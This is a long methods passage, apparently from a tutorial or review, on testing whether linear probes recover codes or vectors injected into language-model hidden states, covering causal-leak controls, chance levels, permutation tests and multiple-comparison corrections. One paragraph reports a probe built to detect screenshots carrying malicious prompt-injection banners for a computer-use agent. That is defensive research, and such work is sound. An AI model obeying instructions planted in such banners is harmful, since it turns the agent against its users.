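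Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, mapped where the values a model has to work out appear in its hidden states. In a typical problem, the model read "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and wrote out its reasoning before answering. They trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and plotted accuracy by position and layer. They also noted the earliest point at which the text determined each value.

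The experiment covered nine models, all from 2024. Before the written reasoning began, each model's best accuracy for A at any position and layer was between 17.8% and 26.0%. Five of the models had a best score of exactly 17.8%, which suggests that their probes had found nothing useful and always named the most common answer. Accuracy at these early positions was therefore a better estimate of chance than the 10% implied by ten possible digits.

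The causal argument does not cover all of these positions. Once the model has read "B = 2 + 3", the text determines A, so a low score there is a finding about the model. Even the first equation can narrow down A, because every value had to be a single digit. After "A = 8 + B", A can only be 8 or 9. An injected code avoids these complications because the earlier text does not narrow it down.

### Finding the cause when the control fails

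If the probe's accuracy at position 30 is significantly above chance, the experimenter can narrow down the cause by running the same passage with two different codes and comparing the hidden states at that position.

| State at position 30 | Next check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the code | Token IDs or position numbers up to position 30 also change | Padding or merged tokens |
| Changes with the code | They stay the same | The model is not causal |
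| Stays the same | Chance accuracy after drawing new labels at random | The original codes depended on the carriers, or the model generated them |
| Stays the same | Still above chance with new labels | A leaky split or a wrong chance level |

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, developed a general form of this comparison. They run a model on two texts that differ only in the last token and record, for each layer, the largest difference between the hidden states at earlier positions. In a correctly implemented causal model, this difference is exactly zero. To test the method, they introduced 192 faults into eight public models. The method traced every fault to the right layer, while inspecting the attention masks revealed none of them.

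Kim and colleagues then found a defect in two published models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B, which combine attention with layers that process text in chunks. An error in a widely used implementation let later tokens affect earlier ones beyond the first chunk. The leak began at position 256 in Zamba2 and position 128 in Nemotron-H, and correcting the faulty lines reduced it to exactly zero in both. The first tests had used texts of only 48 tokens, which were too short to reveal the defect.

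The 80-token passages of the running example would fit into one chunk in either model. But with 200 tokens of instructions before each passage, position 30 of the passage would be position 230 of the text, and in Nemotron-H the state there could contain the code. The comparison should therefore use texts as long as those in the experiment.

A difference of zero can also be misleading. Three Falcon-H1 models passed the test only because they had loaded incorrectly and produced the same output whatever the input. To rule this out, the experimenter should check that the states after the code do change.

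Conversely, a tiny difference may be only rounding error. Two other models showed differences of around 0.00001. When Kim and colleagues varied the size of the change to the later token's vector, these differences stayed about the same, whereas the one in Zamba2 grew roughly 300-fold.

### Models in which later tokens affect earlier ones

In bidirectional models such as BERT, every token can attend to the code, so the signal can reach even the positions before it. Changing the code would change the hidden states throughout the passage. The experimenter needs a different control for these models, such as a zero-dose run.

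Later tokens can also affect earlier ones in some models that otherwise work from left to right. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains that causality holds if the choice of experts for each token depends only on that token's hidden state. It fails under expert-choice routing, where each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, so a later token can displace an earlier one.

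*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculated that in a model with nine such layers, this route could in theory leak more than 50 bits per token, far more than six. The paper also found signs that models use the leaked information. When experts chose among only 512 tokens at a time, training loss fell abnormally, and shuffling the tokens eliminated the drop.

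### Padding and merged tokens

Suppose again that the codes are decimal numbers of one or two tokens, and that the experimenter pads the start of the shorter passages to make all passages equally long. The padding shifts every carrier token before a one-digit code one place later. Unless the software hides the padding from attention and corrects the position numbers, the state of the 30th carrier token may reveal how many digits the code has. Knowing the number of digits is enough to double the accuracy of blind guessing, as calculated earlier for later positions.

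The problem can also arise in the many current models that use rotary position embeddings, which encode only the distance between tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) shows that absolute position still leaks into these models, partly because a token's attention weights depend on how many tokens come before it.

Counting positions from the end of the passage causes a similar error even without padding. The 51st token from the end is the 30th token of an 80-token passage but the 29th of a 79-token one. Comparing the token IDs and position numbers of the saved states will reveal either problem.

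A tokenizer can also merge the last characters of the carrier with the first characters of the code. When this happens, the probe typically beats chance at position 40 but not at position 30. According to *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), which studied prompts that end mid-token, such problems rarely arise in ordinary English text or in chats where special tokens separate the prompt from the response. They may become more common in English with newer tokenizers whose tokens can span several words. Inserting the code as token IDs prevents the merging.

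### Codes that depend on the carrier

If the state stays the same when the code changes, the later code has not affected the earlier state. The carrier may still predict the code, for instance because the experimenter assigned codes in file order or discarded passages in which the code looked out of place. A classifier that sees only the text of the first 30 tokens can help confirm this. If it also beats chance, the problem lies in the choice of carriers, not in the model. If it doesn't, the carrier may still predict the code, since the classifier may just extract less from the text than the language model does.

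If the experimenter asks the model to write a random six-bit code instead of inserting one, the model's answers will probably not be uniformly distributed. When *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) had instruction-tuned models pick a number from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and condition.

The model's earlier hidden states also help determine what it writes, so a probe may be able to predict the bits in advance. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun et al., 2023) tested how much a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B reveals about tokens beyond the next one. At the best layer, a linear model predicted the token after next correctly 29% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only token-pair frequencies. Transplanting the hidden state into a separate run of the model, after a short prompt trained to bring out the information, raised the accuracy to 48%.

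Pal and colleagues included only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favoured predictable text. But a more recent paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), points to the same conclusion. It used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before any answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. Adding the hidden states to surface features of the text raised the AUROC from 0.515 to 0.758.

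If a probe can genuinely predict the bits from hidden states at earlier positions, those positions cannot serve as a control. To preserve the control, the experimenter should draw the bits outside the model and insert them as input.

### Zero dose, late injection and blocked attention

Three other controls remove the signal in different ways. They are especially useful for injected vectors, because injection requires extra code that can contain errors.

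In a zero-dose control, the experimenter assigns labels and runs the whole procedure without injecting anything. If the signal is in the text, the experimenter instead writes the same code, such as 000000, in every passage and keeps the assigned labels. This control uses the same position and layer as the main readout, and it works for bidirectional models. But it cannot detect side effects of the injection. For example, if some codes are longer than others, writing 000000 everywhere removes the difference in length along with the signal.

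In a late-injection control, the experimenter adds the vector after the layer that the probe reads, so the saved hidden states should be identical with and without the injection. This control can catch errors such as unintended memory sharing. The output of layer 24 and the input of layer 25 may be the same block of memory. If the experimenter saves the output without copying it and then adds the vector to the input in place, the saved state changes too.

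The layer of the injection also limits where the signal can appear. A vector added after layer 6 changes the injected token's own state immediately, but attention can carry it to later tokens only from layer 7 on. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found with ridge probes that the signal became readable at later positions in the next layer, although it sometimes took several more layers to peak. Probes on the later tokens' states at layer 6 and below therefore serve as another control and must perform at chance.

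In a blocked-attention control, the experimenter injects the signal as usual but prevents all later tokens from attending to the injected ones. In the running example, tokens 47 to 80 must not attend to tokens 41 to 46 in any layer. Blocking attention from token 60 alone isn't enough, because token 60 could still get the code indirectly through token 50.

The block must come before the softmax. The attention weight that token i gives to token j is

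a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

where s_ij is a score and the sum runs over all the tokens that i can attend to. Setting the scores of the injected tokens to minus infinity removes them completely. If the experimenter instead sets their weights to zero after the softmax, their scores are still in the denominator, so the other weights continue to depend on the code.

If the block is correct, the state at position 60 should be the same for every code. This control detects codes of unequal length, because a code's length still changes the distance between the carrier tokens before it and those after it.

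### An experiment with all three controls

Rubin and colleagues used all three in an experiment that tested whether the location of an injected vector reaches later tokens even when the text contains no instructions or questions. The model, OLMo 3 32B, read nine numbered sentences followed by neutral text. At layer 6, the researchers added a random vector to the words of one sentence. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify that sentence from a hidden state at layer 24.

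The readout tokens were all newlines, directly after the list and after 16, 64 and 256 tokens of neutral text. The researchers compared the pretrained model with three networks of the same architecture that had random weights. For each of three data sets, they trained the probe on 360 trials and tested it on another 180 with different sentences and fresh random vectors. They fitted a new probe for each dose and distance. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

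| Dose | Random weights, 0 tokens | 16 | 64 | 256 | Pretrained, 0 tokens | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 13.1% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 24.3% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 15.9% | 13.5% | 50.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 26.9% | 21.9% | 19.1% | 53.0% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 29.8% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 48.1% | 14.3% |

In the random networks, the probe's accuracy was close to chance at zero dose and rose with the dose at every distance. A model can therefore carry a readable trace of the injection's location without being trained or asked about the injection. The result did not depend on the last sentence, which is closest to the readout. At a dose of 8, when the altered sentence was one of the first eight, the probe was right in 30.6% of trials directly after the list and in 21.9% after 256 more tokens.

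However, the trace depended on the text's layout. At the same dose, previously trained probes still scored 20.6% to 28.9% directly after a new numbered list. When the researchers removed the numbering, which also shortened the text, the scores fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%.

The other two controls did not rely on a probe. Rubin and colleagues subtracted the hidden states of a run without an injection from those of a run with one. When they blocked all attention from later tokens to the altered sentence after layer 6, the difference at the readout positions was exactly zero in both the pretrained and the random networks. Injecting the vector after the readout layer also left the saved states unchanged. The blocking test covered only two held-out trials per sentence position in each dataset, but an exact result like this needs few trials because it has no sampling error.

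### The unexplained zero-dose score

The pretrained model failed the zero-dose control. Directly after the list, the probe was right in 77 of 540 trials, where chance would give 60. A permutation test, which compares the score with scores for shuffled labels, gave p = 0.014. After 256 tokens, the probe was right in 76 trials, with p = 0.018. The same test on the random networks gave p = 0.411 and p = 0.580.

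Rubin and colleagues could not find the cause of the high probe scores at zero dose. They had balanced and shuffled the target positions before choosing the sentences, and their code didn't alter the hidden states at that dose. They then retrained the probes many times on shuffled training labels, and the original scores still looked unusually high by comparison, with adjusted p-values of 0.010 and 0.035.

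The two high scores may have been luck. They come from the same trials, so the second adds little evidence to the first, and the researchers examined many other combinations of dose and distance. There may also have been an accidental link between the labels and the sentences. Both kinds of network used the same data seeds, so the link would have been present for both, but the pretrained model may represent the sentences in a way that makes the link easier for a probe to use. Repeating the control with new sentences and labels would help distinguish luck from a persistent fault.

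Because of this anomaly, Rubin and colleagues compare the pretrained model's scores with its own zero-dose scores as well as with the nominal 11.1%. The choice of baseline matters most at a distance of 256 tokens. At a dose of 4, the probe was right in about 80 of 540 trials. That is 20 more than guessing would give but only about four more than the zero-dose control, so it is no evidence that the probe found a trace of the injection. The researchers also do not conclude that pretraining weakens the trace at this distance, even though the random networks scored higher.

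The evidence is much stronger directly after the list, where accuracy rises from 14.3% at zero dose to 24.3% at a dose of 1 and 50.7% at a dose of 2. A fault that is present without an injection does not explain this sharp increase.

A fault can be stronger at one position than at another, so subtracting the control score from the main score does not always isolate the real signal. Suppose the probe in the running example scores 20% at position 60 but 6% at position 30, on about 500 test passages. If the probe is recognising passages that occur in both the training and test sets, it might recognise them more easily at position 60, and the whole 20%, including the 14-point difference, could be spurious. The experimenter has to find the fault and repeat the experiment before claiming that the code has reached position 60.

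## Setting the chance level and testing against it

With 64 equally likely codes, the nominal chance level is 1.6%, the accuracy of a blind guess. It depends only on the number of labels. The empirical chance level is the average score of the whole procedure when the states contain no information about the signal. It can fall below the nominal level if the split is unbalanced, or rise above it if there is a leak. Experimenters can estimate the empirical level by shuffling the labels or by running a control such as zero dose, where Rubin and colleagues found their unexplained 14.3%. A single score can also be well above either level by luck.

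### When chance is not 1/K

When classes are unequal in size, a classifier can beat 1/K by always giving the most common answer. *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* describes a classifier that did this on a two-class breast cancer data set and was right 72.7% of the time. This can happen even if the experimenter uses each code equally often, because labels derived from the codes can still be unequal. For example, 20 of the 64 codes contain exactly three 1s, so a probe for this property can be right 44/64 = 69% of the time by always answering "no".

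Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal class sizes by averaging the recall of each class, which is the share of its members that the probe labels correctly. A probe that always answers "no" has a recall of 100% on one class and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. In *Development of estrogen receptor beta binding prediction model*, which predicted whether chemicals bind to a hormone receptor, models trained on shuffled labels averaged 84.2% accuracy but 50.0% balanced accuracy.

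Chance also rises if the probe can rule out an option. Suppose the experimenter writes two different symbols from a set of four into each passage. If a probe for the second symbol can decode the first, it can exclude that symbol and guess correctly 1 time in 3 instead of 1 in 4. With K options, chance becomes 1/(K − 1), the baseline that Han and colleagues used for wrong answers.

AUROC has a chance level of 0.5 regardless of class sizes, provided that all the scores come from a single probe. The earlier leave-one-out example doesn't meet this condition because its scores come from many probes.

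For numeric targets, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values in the test set. Always predicting that average gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative R². If the codes are numbers from 0 to 63, their variance is 341. A probe that outputs unrelated numbers with the same average and variance doubles the squared error, so its R² is about −1. An overfitted probe can therefore score well below 0 without having learned anything in reverse. A score of −0.1 may even be evidence of a signal if the same probe averages −0.5 on shuffled labels.

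### The binomial test

If a probe guesses independently on n test passages, with a probability q of being right each time, the probability of at least z correct answers is

P(X ≥ z) = Σ (n choose i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = z to n.

With 480 test passages, guessing one bit gives 240 correct answers on average, and the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/480) = 2.3 percentage points. The lowest score that guessing would reach less than 5% of the time is 259 correct answers, or 54.0%. Guessing the whole code gives 7.5 correct answers on average, and the corresponding threshold is 13 (2.7%). The probe from the first section that names 20% of codes correctly would get 96.

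Neuroscientists who decode brain signals often have far fewer trials, and many have simply compared their accuracy with 50%. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) showed the danger of this by generating 100 sets of random noise, dividing each into arbitrary classes and training three kinds of classifier on them. With small samples, accuracies reached 70% for two classes and 50% for four. The table shows some of the accuracies a classifier has to exceed according to the binomial formula.

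| Examples | Two classes, p < 0.05 | Two classes, p < 0.001 | Four classes, p < 0.05 | Four classes, p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 85.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 39.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 31.2% |

Combrisson and Jerbi found the same problem in real brain recordings made before a stimulus. The recordings came from four patients with electrodes inside the brain, and the labels were the events that came next, so the test closely resembled a readout at position 30. Using more examples reduced the spread of the scores. Changing the number of cross-validation folds or repeating the procedure 20 times had little effect, and testing on one example at a time increased the spread.

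### Counting independent trials

The number of independent trials depends on which hypothesis the experimenter wants to reject. The label-unique split has 16 new codes and 30 test passages for each. If the null hypothesis is that the state at position 60 contains no trace of the code, each passage is an independent trial and the standard error for one bit is 2.3 percentage points.

The null hypothesis could instead be that the state identifies the code but does not record its bits, as with the nonsense words. A bit probe may then give the same answer for all 30 passages with the same code, and so be right or wrong on all of them. In that case the 480 passages count as only 16 independent trials, and the standard error is √(0.25/16) = 12.5 points. A score of 60% is 4.4 standard errors above chance under the first hypothesis but only 0.8 under the second. This is good evidence that the state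 contains some trace of the code, but not that it records the bit. Evidence that it records the bit would require the probe to get 12 of the 16 codes right, or 75%.

Most cases fall between these extremes. With n test passages, m for each code, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between being right on one passage and being right on another with the same code. A ρ of only 0.1 reduces 480 passages to an effective 123 and raises the standard error to 4.5 points.

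In general, a test should resample and permute at the level at which the labels were assigned. The experimenter assigned codes to passages, so a test for any trace of the code should shuffle codes among passages. Each bit string belongs to a code, so a test for a bit format should shuffle bit strings among codes and give all 30 passages that share a code the same new string. If the split relies on complementary pairs, the shuffle should keep each pair together.

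### A permutation test, step by step

A permutation test estimates the distribution of chance scores from the experiment's own data:

1. Run the whole procedure with the real codes and record the score.
2. Shuffle the codes among the passages.
3. Repeat every step that used the codes, including the balanced split, the choice of penalty and the training, and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N shuffled scores, say 999.
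5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (N + 1).

The added 1 stands for the real assignment, which under the null hypothesis is another shuffle. This is true in the running example because the experimenter assigned the codes by shuffling a list. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* used this formula and repeated the whole procedure, including the tuning, for each of 1,000 shuffles.

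It takes less work to shuffle only some of the labels, but this answers a narrower question.

| Labels shuffled | Probe | What the shuffled scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | Trained once, predictions fixed | How often these predictions would match the test codes by luck |
| Training only | Retrained for each shuffle | How well a probe does on the real test codes after training on noise |
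| All, before the split | Retrained for each shuffle | How well the whole procedure does without a signal |

Shuffling the test labels gives nearly the same result as the binomial test, but also accounts for unequal classes. This test is adequate for a single probe and a clean train/test split. *MVPANI*, a software package for analysing brain images, instead shuffles the training labels and retrains the classifier each time.

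Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, also shuffled the training labels. They trained a probe on the hidden states of a model that operates a computer, to detect whether a screenshot contained a banner with malicious instructions. The probe reached a test AUC of 0.998 with the real labels. When trained on shuffled labels, it still fitted the training data perfectly, but its test AUC was 0.492. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the high score, but it doesn't establish what the probe detected. The probe trained on real labels could not distinguish banners with malicious instructions from banners with gibberish (AUC 0.489).

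A full shuffle can also account for a leaky split. In the experiment that reads five states from each passage and divides the 9,600 states at random, the probe can score nearly 100% by recognising passages. If the experimenter shuffles the codes among passages, so that a passage's five states still share a code, the shuffled scores are also nearly 100% and the real score does not stand out. If the experimenter shuffles the 9,600 labels individually, the shuffled scores fall to about 1.6% and the same worthless result looks highly significant. Shuffling only the training labels, even by passage, has the same problem, because a test state then no longer shares a code with the training states from its passage.

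A small effect can still give a low p-value. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, warns that permutation tests can give low p-values even when the data have only weak structure. With 48,000 test passages, an accuracy of 51% on one bit would be more than four standard errors above chance. The experimenter should therefore report the accuracy alongside the p-value.

### What happens when the shuffle ignores groups

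In brain scans, the signal changes slowly and researchers usually present stimuli in blocks, so neighbouring measurements resemble each other and have the same label. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated scans of a brain that did not respond to the stimuli. They kept each block entirely in the training set or the test set, and accuracy averaged 50%, the chance level. But when they tested significance by shuffling labels individually, more than 5% of the simulated experiments were significant at the 5% level. The real labels rise and fall with the slow signal, so a classifier tends to get whole blocks right or wrong together, and its scores vary more than those for individually shuffled labels. Shuffling whole blocks reduced the false positive rate to 5%.

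Groups can raise the average score as well as its spread. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, trained a classifier to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or a house. They used face trials from ten people and house trials from ten others, and the classifier was right 82.4% of the time. To see how much of this came from differences between people, they made two new classes, each with five people from the face group and five from the house group. Across 1,000 such regroupings, the classifier averaged 78.5%. The real score should therefore be compared with 78.5%, not 50%, and it was only just significant (reported p < 0.045).

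A bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by drawing new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. For the bit format, it should draw whole codes with all their passages. Li and colleagues similarly drew whole sessions of computer use because the steps within a session are related. Their test set had only 20 sessions, and the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.705 on another kind of attack ran from 0.600 to 0.818.

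### Two controls for position

If an experimenter pools states from many token positions, a probe may succeed just by detecting each state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced this problem in a study of 25 reasoning tasks. They took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. States from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often than later ones, so position alone could partly predict the label.

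Probes were trained on two kinds of control labels. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by identifying positions. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded there. All states from a question stayed on the same side of the split. The table gives the average AUROC over the 25 tasks and the selectivity against each control.

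| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Selectivity | Qwen 2.5 7B | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | – | 0.796 | – |
| One fixed random label per position | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The empirical chance level was between 0.53 and 0.62, depending on the control, rather than 0.50. The within-position shuffle better estimates how much position contributed to the real scores, because it preserves the relation between position and success. With fixed labels, position determines the label completely, so a probe gains more from identifying position than it could in the real task.

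The choice of baseline matters for the weakest probe, which predicted Qwen's labels on a causal judgement task with an AUROC of 0.524. Its selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position shuffle and −0.021 against the fixed labels. A single within-position shuffle gives a baseline but does not test significance. Even many such shuffles would understate the spread of chance scores, because they break up the strong correlations between states from the same chain of reasoning.

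In the running example, position cannot predict the code because every state comes from the same position in its passage. Position could predict the code if the code appeared in different places and some codes were more common in certain places.

### Random labels at every layer

Probes trained on random labels should stay near chance in every layer. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested this on three models that take both images and text. Probes on the hidden states distinguished runs with a real image from runs with a black one, with a balanced accuracy of at least 99% in the best layer. Hong and Quan then assigned random labels to 1,000 states from the real-image runs and trained a new probe at each layer.

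| Model | Layers | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 48.6% | 45.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 48.5% | 44.9% | 53.0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 | 47.8% | 45.0% | 51.3% |

With 1,000 examples, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the best of 104 independent layers would average about 54%, so a maximum of 53.0% is consistent with chance. The averages are slightly below 50%, possibly because all layers of a model shared the same random labels and a single unlucky draw lowered many scores at once. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, found a similar result in five language models. Their probes predicted, for example, whether a person in a story had acted intentionally, and versions trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance.

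### Searching over layers, positions and probes

An experimenter who tests 32 layers at the 5% level should expect 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 false positives. If the layers were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³² = 81%, and the best layer's accuracy on a single bit would average 54.7% without any signal. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, which makes it less likely that any layer gives a false positive. But when one does, its neighbours often do too, so a single chance fluctuation can produce a convincing band of significant layers.

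Searching over positions, layers and probes produces more false positives. Reading all 34 positions after the code in 32 layers with two kinds of probe takes 2,176 tests, and about 109 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Holm's correction limits the probability of any false positive to 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. The experimenter sorts the 32 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0016 and 0.004. Their thresholds are 0.00156, 0.00161, 0.00167 and 0.00172, so only the layers with the three smallest p-values are significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/32, so it would not have found the third layer significant.

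Permutation tests need enough shuffles to reach these thresholds. *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* applied Holm's method to tests with 500 shuffles on several data sets. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/501 ≈ 0.002. This is low enough when correcting for a handful of data sets, but too high for any result to be significant when correcting for 32 layers.

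The maximum statistic accounts for the similarity between layers. For each shuffle, the experimenter trains probes on all 32 layers with the same shuffled codes and keeps only the highest score. A layer is significant if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* used this method for ten settings of a classifier, with 10,000 shuffles. If the layers are nearly identical, the maximum is hardly higher than a single score and the correction loses almost no statistical power, whereas Holm's method still corrects for 32 tests. Scores on different scales, such as accuracy on one bit and on the whole code, must first be converted to a common scale, or the more variable measure will dominate the maximum.

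Running 1,000 shuffles means training 32,000 probes, but ridge regression makes this feasible. In the solution W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, only Y depends on the codes, so if the training passages stay the same, the experimenter can compute (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ once per layer and multiply it by each shuffled Y.

Another solution is to choose the layer on separate data. The experimenter trains probes for all 32 layers on 1,200 passages, picks the best layer using 240 tuning passages, and tests only that layer on the 480 test passages. This single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. With 240 passages, the standard error of the accuracy on one bit is 3.2 percentage points, so the experimenter may well pick a layer that isn't the best. This can make a real signal harder to detect, but it doesn't make false positives more likely.

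Choosing settings by their cross-validated score and then reporting that score overstates performance. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied this with random data in which the two classes did not differ. They also tested nested cross-validation, where an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop scores them on data not used to choose them. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose their penalties this way. They reported the middle of the three layers they had recorded, rather than selecting a layer for each task. In both models, its average AUROC was within 0.003 of the best layer's, so the choice of layer hardly affected their result.

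### Dependence between folds

Cross-validation uses every code for testing, but the scores from its folds are not independent. If the codes are split into four equal groups and each group is the test set once, any two training sets share two thirds of their codes. A t-test on the four scores does not account for this overlap. Schreiber and Krekelberg found that t-tests gave too many false positives in their simulated brain scans, and even more when they repeated the cross-validation.

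The binomial test also failed when each test set counted as one coin flip. With 15 test sets, it found nothing significant in 1,000 simulated experiments, where a correct test would have given about 50 false positives. When each block was tested ten times in different combinations, and the test counted 150 flips, 16% of the experiments were significant. *MVPA 7*, a set of lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, says that in general, cross-validated accuracies have the right average under chance but not the variance of a binomial distribution.

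A permutation test avoids this problem if the experimenter repeats the whole cross-validation for every shuffle. Each time, the experimenter shuffles the labels before dividing the data into folds and keeps them fixed across the folds. A code then has the same shuffled label whether it is in the training set or the test set, just as it has the same true label in the real analysis.

Repeating the four-way division with new groups makes the average score depend less on any one grouping, but it reuses the same 64 codes. If a bit probe tends to get all examples of a code right or all of them wrong, the standard error for one bit stays at about √(0.25/64) = 6.3 percentage points, no matter how many repeats the experimenter runs.

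## What above-chance recovery shows

Suppose the probe predicts the right code 20% of the time at position 60, shuffling the codes never produces a score close to this, and the controls reveal no problems. This shows that the hidden states at position 60 carry some information about the code, but each stronger conclusion needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The signal is present in the state | A score above chance on new passages, or a proof |
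| The signal is easy to read | Success with a simple probe and a modest number of examples |
| The state carries the signal because of training | A higher score than in networks with random weights |
| The model uses the signal | A change in the model's output when the experimenter removes or swaps the signal |
| The model can report the signal | Correct answers from the model itself, compared with its answers when there is no injection |

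The conclusions are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger one does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a trained model could use a signal that a random network would carry just as well.

### Presence is almost guaranteed

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different states at the last token. The proof uses D(θ), the squared distance between the last-token states of two different prompts in a model with weights θ. The prompts collide if D(θ) = 0.

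The usual parts of a transformer are real-analytic functions of the weights, which means that a power series describes them exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. So if one choice of weights separates the two prompts, almost every choice does.

Some choice of weights always gives two different prompts different last states. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can set the weights so that the last state is just that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ earlier, one can make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first differing token and copy it. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore separate the prompts with probability one. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive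 volume to one with zero volume.

The proof does not cover tokens with identical embeddings, which always collide, or models with rounded weights or activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU. But the paper found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

In the running example, the 64 versions of a passage therefore lead to 64 different states at position 60. Without training a probe, an experimenter who knew the carrier could run the model on all 64 versions, pick the one whose state matched, and be right every time. This would work in an untrained network too. The theorem covers differences in text, not vectors added to the activations, but for those the experimenter can subtract the states of a clean run.

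A probe has a harder task because it isn't given the carrier. The theorem does not guarantee that one simple rule will work on 480 new passages. Even the paper's algorithm for reconstructing a prompt needs the states at every position, and the paper leaves for future work an efficient method that uses only the last state.

A good score from a linear probe is evidence that the code is both present and easy to read. How easy it is to read depends on the number of training examples and on the family of probes, and usable information is explicitly defined relative to that family.

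### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality converts an accuracy into a minimum amount of information. Let K be the number of equally likely labels and e the probe's error rate. Someone who has only the probe's guess can resolve the remaining uncertainty in two steps. Finding out whether the guess is right takes at most

H₂(e) = −e × log₂ e − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

bits. If it is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, K − 1 labels are left, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The probe computed its guess from the state h, so h leaves no more uncertainty than the guess does:

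H(Y | h) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(K − 1).

The state therefore carries at least log₂ K minus this amount.

In Rubin and colleagues' random networks, a probe located an injection among nine sentences 31.5% of the time. Its error rate is 0.685, so the remaining uncertainty about the location is at most 0.899 + 0.685 × 3 = 2.954 bits. Nine balanced options have log₂ 9 = 3.170 bits of uncertainty, so the state contains at least 0.22 bits of information about the location.

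| Score | Minimum information | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 54.0% on one bit | 0.005 bits | 1 |
| 31.5% on nine sentences | 0.22 bits | 3.17 |
| 20% on 64 codes | 0.50 bits | 6 |
| 98.3% on nine sentences | 2.99 bits | 3.17 |

The score of 54.0% is the lowest that was significant on 480 test passages, but it guarantees only 1/200 of a bit of information. An accuracy of 20% at picking the right code out of 64 implies more than twice as much information as the 31.5% accuracy, because the 64-way choice is harder.

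These figures can be far too low, because the inequality assumes that a wrong guess gives no hint of the right answer. If a state always revealed only whether the injection was in the first, middle or last three sentences, a probe would be right a third of the time. Fano's inequality gives 0.25 bits for that accuracy, but the state would carry log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. An experimenter can detect this pattern by tabulating which wrong answers the probe gives for each true label.

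The 31.5% comes from 540 test trials, so its standard error is 2.0 percentage points. At the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, about 27.6%, the minimum falls to 0.15 bits.

### Would an untrained network do as well?

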